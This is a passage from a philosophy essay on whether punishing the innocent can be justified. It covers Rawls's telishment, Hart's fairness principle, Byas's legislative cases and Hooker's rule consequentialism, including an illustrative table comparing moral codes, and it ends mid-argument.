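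This is doubtful as a claim about English. Flew (1954), in *The Justification of Punishment*, called the term "punishment" vague in several directions, with no sharp line where people must stop using it. Benn (1958), in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, included an offence in his definition but allowed it to be "actual or supposed", and he saw no misuse of words in talk of punishing the innocent. People say that the state punished an innocent man whenever a conviction turns out to be mistaken.

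H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, objected, more importantly, that the definition settles nothing even if it is correct. He called Quinton's kind of argument a "definitional stop". Gardner (2008) explains why in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, his introduction to the second edition of Hart's essays. Even if punishment logically requires guilt, we can still ask why we should keep a practice with that requirement instead of one that makes people suffer whenever their suffering would prevent enough crime. The new practice would need a different name, but it could still make innocent people suffer.

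Hart was arguing against Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate who thought punishment was irrational because it made courts worry about guilt and innocence when they should be preventing future harm. Nobody could answer her by defining "punishment", since she wanted to replace the practice. Nayfeld, in *Hart/Wootton Debate*, thinks people declared Hart the winner too quickly. He reads Wootton as proposing that courts look at the facts and choose measures to prevent reoffending, without asking whether the accused had a fair opportunity to obey the law.

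### Rawls's judge and legislator

Rawls agreed, in a footnote, that deliberate "punishment" of the innocent necessarily involves fraud, but he did not rest his defence of utilitarianism on the meaning of the word. He thought the real question was whether utilitarians had committed themselves to making innocent people suffer for the good of society, whatever anyone calls it. His answer starts with a son asking his father two questions. If the son asks why J went to jail yesterday, the father says J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones, so that everybody can sleep at night.

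Rawls assigned these two ways of reasoning to different offices. A legislator deciding what to forbid, and with what penalties, should look forward and ask what will benefit society in the long run. A judge should look back and ask only whether the accused broke the law and what penalty the law attaches to the offence. A legislator can therefore have good utilitarian reasons to appoint judges who do not reason as utilitarians.

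People who reject utilitarianism can also separate the legislator's reasons from the judge's. In *Constructing a Theory of Punishment, Desert, and the Distribution of Punishments*, Scheid (1997) describes how Ross did this in 1930. Ross let legislators consider expediency as well as justice, but he thought that a published criminal code amounts to a promise, which the judge has to keep. Part of the promise is that citizens who do nothing forbidden will not be punished. A judge who frames someone breaks that promise, and for Ross the duty to keep promises did not depend on utility.

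Rawls next defined the institution that he wanted utilitarians to defend. A person suffers punishment when the recognised legal authorities deprive him of some of a citizen's normal rights on the ground that he has violated a rule of law. A trial with due process must have established the violation. The rule must clearly specify both the offence and the penalty, the courts must interpret statutes strictly, and the statute must predate the offence. Rawls then asked whether utilitarian arguments would also support very different institutions that people would find cruel and arbitrary.

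Rawls took his test case from Carritt, who had argued that "we" might find it expedient to hang an innocent man as an example. Rawls asked who "we" were, since Carritt had not said whether a judge, a legislator or a group of private citizens would have the power to decide this, or by what authority. Without those details, there is no institution to evaluate. Rawls supplied them by describing an institution he called telishment, in which senior judges consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature. The judges may then arrange a trial to condemn an innocent man if they think this would be best for society, but only during a wave of offences like the one they charge him with.

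Rawls thought a utilitarian justification of telishment "most unlikely", and its dangers are easy to see. Nobody could easily check what these officials were doing or tell whether a particular deception was authorised. The public would know that the institution existed, so when a court convicted someone, they would not know whether it had punished or telished him, or whether to feel sorry for him. They would also wonder whether they might be next. Deterrence would suffer too, because punishment works rather like a price system, in that people who know the penalty for an act can decide not to do it. Rawls compared an institution for "punishing" the innocent to a system where prices change at random from day to day and people learn the price of something only after agreeing to buy it.

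### Rules that summarise and rules that define

Rawls's case against telishment depends on a prediction about how an institution would work, but he also had an argument about the logic of rules that doesn't depend on predictions. Philosophers often treat a rule as a summary of past decisions. On this view, people worked out case by case what would be best, noticed that cases of a certain kind usually came out the same way, and made a rule to save time. One of Rawls's examples is a rule against telling fatally ill people the truth when they ask about their illness. Someone can be ill, ask the question and get an answer whether or not such a rule exists. On this view the rule is only a guide, and anyone with good reason to think their case is unusual may set it aside and apply the utilitarian principle directly.

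Other rules define a practice and make certain actions possible. Without baseball, people could still throw a ball or swing a piece of wood, but they couldn't strike out or steal a base. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, everyone would assume he was joking. He may think baseball would be better with four strikes and campaign for the change, but while batting he can't treat the three-strike rule as advice. Rawls imagines Bentham making a similar joke about cricket, saying that he runs to the other wicket after his partner's good hit because it is best on the whole.

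Rawls thought punishment was clearly a practice of this sort. Without a legal system there are no trials, verdicts or sentences, and a judge has only the powers the rules give him. He may have some discretion over the length of a sentence, but no general authority to do whatever he thinks best. If he wants to question the rules, he has to take on the role of a reformer and consider the practice as a whole, not just the defendant before him. On this view, critics who imagine a utilitarian judge calculating the benefits of a framing have treated the rules of his office as summaries.

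This also gives Rawls an answer that Hare and Smart lacked to the official who has excellent evidence that his case is a real exception. For Rawls, the quality of that evidence is irrelevant, just as a batter wouldn't get a fourth strike even if he could prove that it would be best.

But the comparison with games also shows that this argument leaves open whether someone should always do what his role requires. Suppose kidnappers will kill five people unless a batter strikes out on purpose. He can certainly defend doing so, though not as good baseball. The rules determine what counts as a strikeout and what he is supposed to be trying to do as a player, but not whether he should put five lives before the game. Foot's judge, likewise, can know that his office does not permit him to frame anyone and still ask whether he should abuse that office.

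Rawls did not claim to have settled that. He described his point as a logical one that does not imply anything about whether to accept the practices of one's society, and he thought practices define relatively few actions in moral life. A utilitarian could go further and hold that results matter only in choosing practices, so that breaking the rules of a justified practice is wrong even when it would do more good. The utilitarian would then have to defend that restriction, as do people who judge whole moral codes by their results.

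### Whether a narrower exception would pass

Even if only practices need a utilitarian justification, Rawls tested one that was likely to fail. Telishment gives officials wide power to deceive everybody on nothing more than their own opinion. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) include the question of whether utilitarian considerations would definitely lead people to reject telishment, and Rawls himself claimed only that they probably would. It is less clear that people would reject practices that limit the officials' power or put only some people at risk.

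Pittman's *Punishment and Race* (1997) describes a practice that puts only some people at risk. Officials and juries presume that members of one social group are more likely than others to be guilty. The police concentrate on that group and arrest more of its members, and the arrest figures then seem to confirm the presumption. Legislators set harsher sentences for the crimes that its members are more likely to commit. Pittman calls this practice "racialment" and says it is close to how criminal justice in the United States treats young Black men. Rawls had relied on the public's fear that anyone might be punished next, but people outside the group have little reason for that fear, and they tend to believe the official statistics.

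Pittman's officials do not knowingly convict innocent people, so racialment is not a form of telishment. But his point about fear applies to telishment too. A law could in effect confine telishment to an unpopular minority, as a sheriff does when he frames a Black man to satisfy a white mob. A utilitarian would have to count the minority's terror, which might be very great. But he could no longer say that everybody would feel insecure, and the rest of his case would depend on how many people were affected.

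An exception could also be narrow in a different way. A published rule could allow the highest court to condemn an innocent person only if nothing else would prevent an enormous catastrophe. In most scapegoat cases, such a rule would defeat itself, because the crowd has to believe that the man is guilty, and people who knew about the rule would doubt it. But in a case that somebody put to Anscombe, a government is threatened with hydrogen bombs by an enemy who wants a particular man dead and may not care whether he did anything. There the court could act openly, so people would have little reason to doubt ordinary convictions.

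The obvious utilitarian objection is that the rule would encourage threats, because enemies would know that threats could work. This might be enough to defeat the proposal, but the question is much closer than it is for telishment. When Rawls discussed promises, he wrote that utilitarians would want every practice to allow the defence that keeping to it would have had extremely severe consequences. He rightly distinguished this defence from a general permission to do whatever is best on the whole. But if "every practice" includes criminal trials, his utilitarian has already accepted an exception for catastrophes. So Rawls has a strong argument against letting officials condemn innocent people whenever they see a benefit in it, but hardly any against a rule that lets them do so in a disaster.

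### Hart's two questions

Hart agreed with Rawls that justifying the institution is different from deciding whom to punish. In "Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment", a lecture he gave in 1959, he argued, much as Bentham would have, that the "general justifying aim" of punishment is to reduce crime. He treated whom courts may punish as a question of "distribution", and answered that they may punish only people who have broken the law. Rawls had hoped that utility would support both answers, but Hart thought that the limit on distribution needed support from a separate value.

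Hart started with Bentham's attempt to derive the limit from deterrence. Bentham had said it was pointless to punish people whom a threat could not have influenced, such as someone who acted by accident or was insane. Hart called this a "spectacular non sequitur" because it shows only that threatening such people is pointless. *Hart's Combined Theory* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that punishing them might still reduce crime, because everybody else would see that inventing an excuse would not save them. Likewise, hanging a scapegoat cannot deter him from a crime he never committed, but it may deter others who think he did it.

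Hart used Nazi laws to show that the limit does not come from the retributivist aim of making wrongdoers suffer for their immorality, as retributivists might suppose. Some of those laws forbade people to help the sick or destitute of a persecuted group. Someone who broke such a law did nothing immoral, and may have done his duty. Yet convicting people who had not broken it would have been a further injustice. So people care about restricting punishment to offenders even where the offenders deserve none.

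Hart himself based the restriction on fairness to the people whom the law might punish. He would punish only those who, when they acted, had the normal capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. People can plan their lives under such a system because they can find out what the law forbids and the penalty for breaking it, and can expect the courts to leave them alone if they obey. The scapegoat obeyed the law and could not have avoided punishment by choosing differently. In a passage that Scheid quotes, Hart says that this fairness remains an intelligible ideal even if people obey the law less than they would under strict liability, where courts convict without asking about intention.

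Hart's readers disagree about whether a consequentialist could accept this ground. On Pomona College's reading, Hart appeals to principles of justice that have nothing to do with good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats his limits as non-consequentialist constraints on a consequentialist aim. But Gardner thinks Hart's argument for the limit is instrumental throughout. On his reading, punishment affects both the amount of wrongdoing and people's freedom, and Hart wanted courts to distinguish the innocent from the guilty because this gives people more control over their lives. If Gardner is right, a consequentialist who values freedom as well as safety can accept Hart's limit without relying on retributivist principles.

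He would not get a side constraint, however. If the limit is meant to maximise people's freedom to avoid punishment by their choices, a judge who could save five innocent people from a corrupt prosecutor by having another innocent person convicted would seem to have good reason to do it. The judge has to refuse only if he owes fairness to each defendant separately, and then the limit no longer depends on results alone. Hart wrote of maximising freedom but also of justice to the individuals whom we punish, so his text supports both readings.

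Gardner's own objection to Hart is that punishing someone means making him suffer *for* a wrong, so the wrong, real or supposed, must be one of the punisher's reasons. In Hart's theory, a person's guilt only removes an objection to punishing him, and all the positive reasons come from preventing crime. Gardner concludes that Hart has defended a practice that protects the innocent as punishment does but is not quite punishment. He therefore sees some "vestigial insight" in the definitional stop, which Hart had dismissed. He thinks Hart's mixed theory is not mixed enough, and should allow that a past wrong gives some reason to punish, perhaps because punishment condemns the wrong. This objection doesn't weaken Hart's protection of the innocent, which would be the same whatever the practice was called.

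### What a justified exception gives up

Hart accepted that the rule against punishing the innocent could have exceptions, so he could not criticise Rawls merely for allowing them. He objected to the utilitarian view of what is lost when someone makes an exception. If a judge condemns an innocent man to prevent something terrible, the utilitarian sees a loss of utility, because breaking the rule does harm, and a larger gain in utility. Gardner compares this to turning a small amount of yoghurt into a larger amount of the same yoghurt, which nobody has any reason to regret. Hart thought that the judge sacrifices something of a different kind, and that a theory of punishment should recognise this.

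Gardner thinks this complaint misses Rawls's main point. Rawls had argued that a rule can be a reason in its own right, not just a summary of the reasons behind it, and can require something other than what the balance of those reasons would have supported. A judge who breaks such a rule has failed to do something he had a reason to do. He can rationally regret this even if he was justified and every reason in the case comes from the value of avoiding suffering. So regret requires separate reasons, but they can all come from the same value. Gardner adds that Rawls may still have failed to give guilt and innocence their proper place in punishment, although Hart has not shown this.

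He is surely right that someone who cares about only one value can have regrets. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two dying patients may regret the death of the one she could not treat, even though the life she saved was worth just as much. Nothing compensates the patient who died. In the same way, a utilitarian judge can regret the scapegoat's death.

Hart wanted the judge to regret not only the man's death but also having done him an injustice. Gardner gives the judge a rule that he failed to follow, but a judge can also fail to follow a rule about filing deadlines. For the regret to be of the right kind, the judge must have owed it to this man to keep the rule. A utilitarian can write the rule in those terms, and perhaps should, since judges who think they owe defendants a true verdict will be more reliable than judges who think they are following a useful policy. But the utilitarian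 can explain why the judge owed this to the man only by describing how useful it is for judges to think so. Smart, who condemned "rule worship", would also deny that the rule gives the judge any further reason once he has counted all the effects. So Gardner's defence works only for a utilitarian who already accepts Rawls's view of what rules are over Smart's.

### Altman's division of labour

Matthew Altman revived the division between legislators and judges in *A Theory of Legal Punishment* (2021). According to Byas, Altman believes that the state has several obligations that do not reduce to one another, including preserving public order and expressing the public's rightful resentment of wrongdoing. So consequentialists and retributivists have each described a genuine obligation, and Altman has to determine which officials should act on which.

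Altman assigns the obligations according to what each group of officials can know. Legislators can hold inquiries and compare policies, so they are best placed to judge how a law will affect public order. A court examines one defendant and one set of events, so it is best placed to judge exactly how guilty that person is. Since nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do, the duty to produce good results falls mainly on the legislature, and the duty to express deserved resentment mainly on the courts. Legislators therefore weigh results when they decide what to forbid and set a range of penalties, and courts weigh guilt when they convict and sentence.

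The argument from knowledge makes good sense of ordinary cases. A judge who sentences a burglar has little idea how an extra year in prison will affect burglary across the country. The argument is much weaker in Foot's case, where the mob is outside the courthouse and the judge may know better than any legislator what it will do. Altman also rejects consequentialist reasoning by judges because it could lead them to punish the innocent, and a court that condemns a man it knows to be innocent expresses no rightful resentment towards him. But these are reasons of justice, and they protect the scapegoat more than the limits of a judge's knowledge do.

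### The mob at the legislature

Altman's, Rawls's and Hart's judges will all refuse the mob. Whitley Kaufman, among other critics, objects to such theories, calling them hopelessly ad hoc. Byas grants for the sake of argument that the division between legislators and judges is principled and coherent, but argues that it doesn't help, because a mob can threaten a legislature as easily as a court. He argues that if legislators must do whatever has the best results, they could face cases in which they have to do something just as objectionable as framing a man.

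In the case he calls Political Necessity, the governing party has an ideal penal policy. The opposition wants to criminalise many harmless activities and replace existing penalties with brutal ones that would make crime worse, such as public torture or prison in deliberately inhumane conditions. The opposition is about to win a landslide, and reliable polls show that the governing party can stay in power only by introducing some of those brutal penalties itself.

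His other case, Safer Sacrifice, assumes that laws against blasphemy are unjust. If the state does nothing, vigilantes will savagely attack blasphemers. The police and the army cannot stop them, and many officers sympathise with them. If the legislature passes a blasphemy law, enforced mostly by fines, this will satisfy enough of the vigilantes to end the danger.

Legislators who look only to results must adopt the brutal penalties in one case and the blasphemy law in the other. Byas thinks they would then be doing what seemed so perverse when the judge did it. They would make some people suffer merely to protect others, let the most unreasonable people in the country decide what is right, and turn a law meant to protect the public against some of its members.

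Safer Sacrifice also challenges a step in Rawls's argument. Rawls expected retributivists to worry that people who break laws made on utilitarian grounds might not deserve punishment. He replied that a utilitarian legislator forbids only acts that would spread terror and alarm if the state tolerated them, and that retributivists will hardly deny that such acts are wrong. In Byas's case, tolerating blasphemy spreads terror, but only because other people react violently to the blasphemy. The blasphemer therefore breaks a law justified on utilitarian grounds but has done nothing to deserve a fine.

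Byas considers two replies that defenders of mixed theories might make. They could deny that giving in has the best results, since there may be another way to win the election, and a party that adopts cruel penalties to keep power may lose its best activists and encourage its opponents to demand more. Or they could accept the conclusion and say that a fine is a minor harm compared with the murders it prevents. Byas answers that Nielsen had already defended the judge in both these ways. If the replies work for legislators, they also work for a judge who frames someone, so a mixed theory was never needed to deal with the scapegoat.

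The replies may not be equally good, though. Many people who would never frame an innocent man for execution might vote to fine blasphemy if that were the only way to stop a massacre. The penalties in Political Necessity are more severe, but they fall on people who have committed crimes and could have avoided them. If our reactions to the cases differ, the defender of a mixed theory has to accept a less counterintuitive result than the act consequentialist does. Byas could change the example to make blasphemy a capital crime, and people would then probably react more as they do to Foot's judge.

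A defender might also reply that the objection concerned punishing the innocent, and that a blasphemer who breaks a published law is not legally innocent, because he had fair warning. Byas answers that legislators who care only about results could rush the law through without warning, or apply it to things people said before it existed. He adds a case without a mob. Suppose the public wrongly believes that some legitimate kind of business is a front for organised crime, and takes its presence as a sign that crime is tolerated. Legislators might then deter crime by banning a trade they know to be honest.

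Rawls and Hart both place limits on the legislature, so they can object to retroactive laws, which are a problem for a theory without such limits. Rawls's definition of punishment requires that the statute existed before the offence, and he could argue that retroactive laws fail the utilitarian test for the same reason as random prices. Hart's principle rules them out more directly, because nobody has a fair opportunity to obey a law that does not exist yet. Hart separated the questions that punishment raises rather than the offices of legislator and judge, and his fairness principle applies to both. His objection to strict liability, for example, was an objection to something that legislatures enact. However, the principle does not rule out a blasphemy law that gives proper warning, since anyone can avoid the fine by keeping quiet.

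Byas has a further case in which legislators do cause courts to punish the legally innocent. He takes the idea from Saul Smilansky, who argued that utilitarians might have to lower the standard of proof to suppress crime. In Byas's version, a lower standard would not reduce crime, but voters want it for certain offences, and the better party will lose power unless it agrees. Its legislators know that more innocent people will go to prison, though not which ones. The judges will not know that the people they convict are innocent, so nobody frames anyone. But the legislators knowingly bring about the false convictions and accept them for what they gain, which is enough for Byas's purpose.

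He challenges his opponents to name a wrong in punishing the innocent that a legislature could not also commit. One candidate is the lie about a particular man. The judge who convicts the scapegoat declares that this man committed the crime, knowing that he did not, whereas the blasphemer pays a fine for something he really did. This difference matters, but a legislature can lie too, by calling an honest trade a front for gangsters and banning it. And the lie is surely not the worst part of framing someone, because people would be almost as appalled if the judge announced that the man was innocent and hanged him anyway.

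The remaining option is to put limits of justice on the legislature too. Its members might accept negative retributivism, the principle that only those who deserve punishment may be punished, and no more than they deserve. They would still choose among permissible laws by their results, but the principle would rule out the blasphemy law and the brutal penalties. Altman briefly endorses it as part of his theory. Byas admits that it might solve the problem, but finds it unclear whether Altman means it to guide legislators.

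He has two doubts about it. The first is that legislators writing the criminal law would need to know what people deserve before any law exists, and many people adopt mixed theories partly because they think nobody can measure this. If anyone can measure desert well enough to limit a legislature, retributivists can measure it well enough to write the laws. His other doubt is that the theory would stop being mixed in any interesting sense. Most retributivists already believe that desert determines which punishments are permissible and that results only determine which of these are worth imposing.

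The doubt about measurement is less serious than Byas suggests. Legislators don't need a complete scale of desert to know that a blasphemer deserves nothing or that a thief doesn't deserve torture, just as a person can know that a price is outrageous without knowing the right one, though they would need much more to set the exact sentence for every crime. His doubt about retributivism is partly about labels, but a consequentialist can't dismiss it for that reason, because the blasphemers are now safe only as long as the legislators accept a principle of desert that is not derived from its good effects.

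## Rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialists want to derive a limit that binds legislators as well as judges from good results. Rawls tested single practices such as punishment by their results, but rule consequentialists test whole moral codes and judge acts by the best one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), Brad Hooker, a philosopher at the University of Reading, names George Berkeley as arguably the first rule consequentialist. Berkeley wrote in 1712 that the public good should guide us in framing general laws, but that in daily life "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

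If a judge refuses to frame a man when framing him would have had better results, then on Hare's view the judge acts wrongly, but from an admirable habit. A rule consequentialist can say that the judge acts rightly.

### Hooker's principle

Hooker set out the most developed version in a 2000 book, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of it, *Ideal Code, Real World*, gives his principle in full. An act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one with the greatest expected value in terms of well-being if "the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" internalises it. Well-being counts for somewhat more when it goes to the worst off, and the burdens of getting people to internalise a code count against it. If two or more codes tie for best, the one closest to conventional morality determines what is wrong.

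Internalising a rule involves more than obeying it. People who have internalised a rule against lying are reluctant to lie, feel guilty when they do, and resent other people's lies. Some early rule consequentialists counted only the effects of people obeying the rules. Hooker counts all the effects of people internalising the code, including the reassurance of knowing that others have internalised it too.

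A code's expected value depends on justified estimates of probability, not on whatever people believe. Hooker prefers expected to actual value because nobody can know which code would turn out best, and because blaming people for following rules whose bad effects they could not foresee would be unfair. So if the best code forbids framing, nothing the crowd does afterwards can make a judge's refusal to frame someone wrong.

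The phrase "each new generation" limits which burdens count. Hooker counts the burden of teaching a code to children who have no morality yet, but not the burden of persuading adults to give up a bad one, because otherwise people's attachment to racist rules would count in those rules' favour. He wants the theory to yield the same code for Mississippi in the 1960s as for Michigan. McCloskey's sheriff therefore can't appeal to the pain his townspeople would feel at giving up lynching.

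Hooker sets the overwhelming majority at about 90 per cent. If everybody accepted good rules, there would be hardly any crime. Rules about punishment would then take effort to teach and achieve almost nothing, so the best code would leave them out. Michael Ridge objected that 90 per cent is arbitrary, and proposed averaging a code's value over every level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, reply that an arbitrary figure does little harm if the resulting rules are plausible. They add that an average can mislead. A code worth 323 if everybody accepts it, but −10 if only half or hardly any do, averages 101, so it ranks above a code worth 100 at all three levels.

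Hooker took the figure of 90 per cent from Richard Brandt, an American philosopher who had defended rule utilitarianism since 1959. Brandt counted an act as right if the code that would be best for the agent's own society permits it, whereas Hooker wants one code for everyone. Brandt's version could therefore permit judges in one country to frame an innocent person but forbid it in another, for instance if people in the first country trust the courts so little that a framing would hardly make things worse.

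Brandt also thought that a theory which counts only well-being favours fairly equal shares, because money does more for the poor than for the rich. Hooker gives extra weight to the worst off. This weighting might help a scapegoat from a persecuted minority, but the people the mob threatens to kill may belong to the same minority. Brandt argued for his theory by imagining people who agree on a code when they all know the relevant facts and nobody has superior bargaining power. Hooker argues that his theory fits our moral convictions, and he relies on this difference from Brandt when critics accuse him of incoherence.

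### Three codes compared

According to the encyclopedia entry, rules about punishment would serve mainly to deter crime and keep dangerous people off the streets, and perhaps also to appease victims' "primitive lust for revenge". Hanging a scapegoat whom everybody believes guilty can also deter people and satisfy that lust, so the code needs a separate rule about whom courts may punish. It could always forbid knowingly punishing the innocent, allow it whenever officials expect a net benefit, or allow it only to prevent a disaster.

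Invented figures can show how the comparison works, with losses counted in lives or equivalent harms. Suppose that over one generation, officials in one country will face 50 cases like Foot's, in which they could save five people by having one hanged. Each refusal loses a net 4 lives, or 200 altogether. There is also a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster in which one innocent person's death would save 20,000 others. Refusing then too would add an expected loss of about 0.01 × 20,000 = 200. The absolute ban therefore forgoes benefits worth about 400 lives, and the ban with a disaster exception forgoes 200.

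Allowing exceptions also does harm. Suppose that if officials may frame people whenever they expect a net benefit, they also do it 500 times by mistake or for corrupt reasons, and 2 lives are lost each time. If they may do it only to prevent a disaster, suppose there are 20 false alarms, with 2 lives lost in each. People who know about the exceptions will also trust the courts less. Put this loss at 600 for the wide exception and 60 for the narrow one, and the loss from teaching the exceptions at a further 50 and 20 respectively.

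| Code | Benefits forgone | Misuse | Public insecurity | Extra teaching | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Exception for any expected net benefit | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 50 | 1,650 |
| Exception only to prevent disaster | 200 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 320 |

Either misuse or insecurity alone would be enough to defeat the wide exception. It would still lose 1,050 with no insecurity, and 650 with no misuse. For it to do better than the disaster exception, misuse and insecurity together would have to fall from 1,600 to less than 270.

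The absolute ban and the disaster exception are much closer in value, and the choice between them depends mostly on how likely a disaster is. The disaster exception loses 120 to misuse, insecurity and teaching, so it is worth having only if the chance of a disaster exceeds 120 in 20,000, or 6 in 1,000. At 4 in 1,000, the absolute ban would be the better code.

Hooker favours the disaster exception as part of a general rule that people should prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules to do it. How bad the disaster must be depends on which rule they would break. In a passage quoted in Woodard's *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (2022), Hooker says that a small disaster justifies breaking a small promise, but that only "a much larger disaster" justifies seriously injuring innocent people. It is hard to say exactly what counts as a disaster, but five deaths would presumably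 not be enough, in which case Foot's judge must refuse. Woodard argues that the exception is not ad hoc, because a code that includes it does better by the theory's own test than one that doesn't. This is true if disasters are likely enough, so the exception, like the ban, depends on estimates.

Except when disaster threatens, the ban works like one of Nozick's side constraints, because it forbids a judge to have one innocent person convicted even to save five others from Nozick's corrupt prosecutor. A rule requiring judges to minimise false convictions would let them decide when a false conviction was worthwhile, which would invite the same misuse that was the reason for rejecting the wide exception. Woodard thinks rule consequentialism can explain such constraints much better than act consequentialism, whose defenders have to claim that a person's own wrongs are worse, relative to him,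 than the same wrongs done by others.

If officials were almost infallible and the public almost impossible to frighten, misuse and insecurity might well come to less than 270, and the best code would then let officials frame people whenever they expected it to do good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics who object that some familiar moral rules hold necessarily, whatever human beings are like. A rule consequentialist has to accept that framing would be permissible in such a society, but can add, as act consequentialists do about fanciful cases, that our horror of framing may be unreliable there.

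### Whether exceptions swallow the rule

David Lyons gave the best-known version of the collapse objection in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). According to this objection, a rule consequentialist must keep adding useful exceptions to his rules until the rules require exactly what act consequentialism requires. *Utilitarianism and Justice*, a University of Maryland lecture handout, applies the argument to the ban on punishing the innocent.

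Suppose that in 200 past cases, punishing an innocent person would have done more harm than good. Those cases support the rule "don't punish the innocent". In the 201st case, the public believes that an innocent man is guilty, and punishing him would end a riot. Something must make this case different, perhaps that nobody but the judge will ever know he is innocent. Call these circumstances C. The rule "don't punish the innocent except in C" gives the best result in all 201 cases, while the simpler rule gives it in only 200. Somebody who chooses rules for their results should therefore prefer the amended rule. The same reasoning applies to each further exception, until rule consequentialism gives the same verdict as act consequentialism on every act. It would then require Foot's judge to frame the innocent man.

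The argument succeeds against anyone who judges a code only by what happens when people comply with it. Hooker also counts what it takes to get people to accept the code and how they behave once they know that others accept it. In an example from his encyclopedia entry, a complicated code would produce 5 more units of value than a simple one once people had accepted it. But teaching the complicated code would subtract 7 units and teaching the simple one only 1, so the complicated code ends up 1 unit worse.

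The difficulty of teaching exceptions isn't enough to justify the ban on punishing the innocent, because "except when it would stop a riot and nobody will find out" isn't hard to learn. Trust matters more, and Hooker asks how far we would rely on people if we knew their rules were full of such exceptions. The exception for secret framings would also defeat itself, as a published one would in most scapegoat cases, because the crowd would also have learned that such framings were allowed.

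The Maryland handout gives a related reply: someone disposed to follow the amended rule may risk sliding into a worse character, so a disposition to follow the blunter rule may do more good. *Rule Consequentialism Makes Sense After All* (2011) challenges an earlier step in the objection, arguing that it assumes a particular view of what is feasible, on which it is a mistake to treat rules as the relevant constraint. Perhaps a judge cannot choose to frame one person without also becoming a judge who frames people. The comparison in the 201st case would then leave out part of the harm.

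The disaster exception does not make rule consequentialism collapse into act consequentialism, since it applies only when much more is at stake on one side. Act consequentialism would require the judge to frame someone for even a slight gain. But the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought that act consequentialists could get similar flexibility by treating rules as rules of thumb, and she doubted that Hooker's theory avoids difficulties any better than a sophisticated act consequentialism. She still called his theory the best version of rule consequentialism available, and thought it would attract people who are convinced that some acts are simply wrong.

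### Rule worship and incoherence

If rule consequentialism doesn't collapse into act consequentialism, the best code will sometimes forbid the act with the best results. Smart called obeying the code in such cases rule worship. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* (Rajczi 2016) quotes a 1956 passage in which Smart said he could understand someone doing an act because it has the best results, but not because it belongs to a class of acts that usually have the best results. He compared the second reason to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers have played.

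Hooker replies in his encyclopedia entry that rule consequentialists will break a rule when following it would be disastrous, because their code itself tells them to prevent disasters. This answers the fear that the theory would let a city burn for the sake of a rule. But if five deaths are not a disaster, Foot's judge must still let five people die to spare one, and Hooker's reply does not answer Smart's question of why the judge should do so.

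The incoherence objection turns Smart's question into a charge that rule consequentialism is inconsistent. A rule consequentialist seems to believe that only good results matter in themselves, and he bans framing for that reason. But he then refuses to judge a particular framing by its results. In *The Incoherence Objection in Moral Theory*, Wiland (2010) treats Smart's complaint as one instance of a more general objection, which can also apply to some non-consequentialist theories, such as contractualism, which derives moral principles from what people could agree to. But he excludes versions of rule utilitarianism like Hooker's, in which the value of the rules does not come only from the utility of complying with them.

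Hooker rejects the objection's premise that he aims to maximise the good. On his theory, we should select rules by their results, and those rules determine which acts are wrong. The theory doesn't also require people always to maximise the good, so it can consistently forbid an act that would. Nor do people need to have that aim to accept the theory. They may want above all to act in ways they can defend impartially, and believe that rule consequentialism is the best account of which rules are impartially justified.

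Some people do reach rule consequentialism by starting from consequences. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker sets out their argument that if the overriding goal of morality is to produce good consequences, the best moral theory for people to accept is presumably whichever one will produce the best consequences. In the encyclopedia he concedes that the reply to the incoherence objection seems weaker for people who begin this way, because their starting point is very close to the aim of maximising the good.

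Hooker therefore defends rule consequentialism instead by something like reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and considered judgments to one another until they fit. He argues that the theory matches our moral convictions and ties them together better than its rivals do, and that it helps us where we are uncertain or disagree. Part of his evidence for the theory is the conviction that judges must not frame people. This raises the question of whether fitting our convictions is enough to answer the charge that the theory is ad hoc.

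### Card's dilemma

Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that Hooker's theory is either inconsistent or "desperately unmotivated" as a form of consequentialism. If the theory recognises no ultimate moral value except good results, ranked in the same way for everybody, Card thinks it is inconsistent to call an act wrong when it has the best results. If the theory relies on some other ultimate value, he thinks it is unmotivated. He suspects that Hooker gives moral value to agreement with our intuitions, since Hooker uses considered convictions to break ties between codes. But agreeing with our intuitions does not make an act's results better.

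Hooker (2007), in *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency*, answers that we want a moral theory to systematise our convictions and justify them impartially, but that these aims are not further values on the same level as the good results the theory counts. This is surely right. A chemist can likewise prefer the simpler of two theories without treating simplicity as one of the things the theories describe. Hooker's encyclopedia entry also gives a consequentialist rationale for the tie-break. Large changes in a society's morality tend to have unexpected effects, and most of these seem to be bad, so the more familiar of two equally promising codes is safer.

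Hooker also distinguishes a standing commitment to do good for others from an overarching commitment to maximise the good. A rule consequentialist judge can have the first commitment, and want very much to save the five hostages, without believing that every means of saving them is permissible.

These answers show that the theory is consistent. The force of the other half of Card's dilemma depends on what a person wants from a moral theory. Someone who wants to organise his moral convictions has the motive Hooker describes. But someone else may have become a consequentialist because he couldn't see what besides results could make an act right or wrong. Hooker's argument gives him little reason to judge the hanging by a rule rather than by its own results, so he may admire the code and still think the judge should break it.

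### What reason the judge has to refuse

Rajczi thinks Hooker has defeated the usual incoherence objection, but he restates it as a problem about moral reasons. Rule consequentialism ranks codes by how much good they would do if people accepted and followed them. This suggests that the good matters in itself and that more of it is better, and it is natural to think that the more good an act does, the more moral reason we have to do it. If so, a judge who could save five lives by framing one man, who would die as a result, has the most moral reason to frame him. But framing him is wrong under rule consequentialism, so the judge would have the most moral reason to do something morally wrong.

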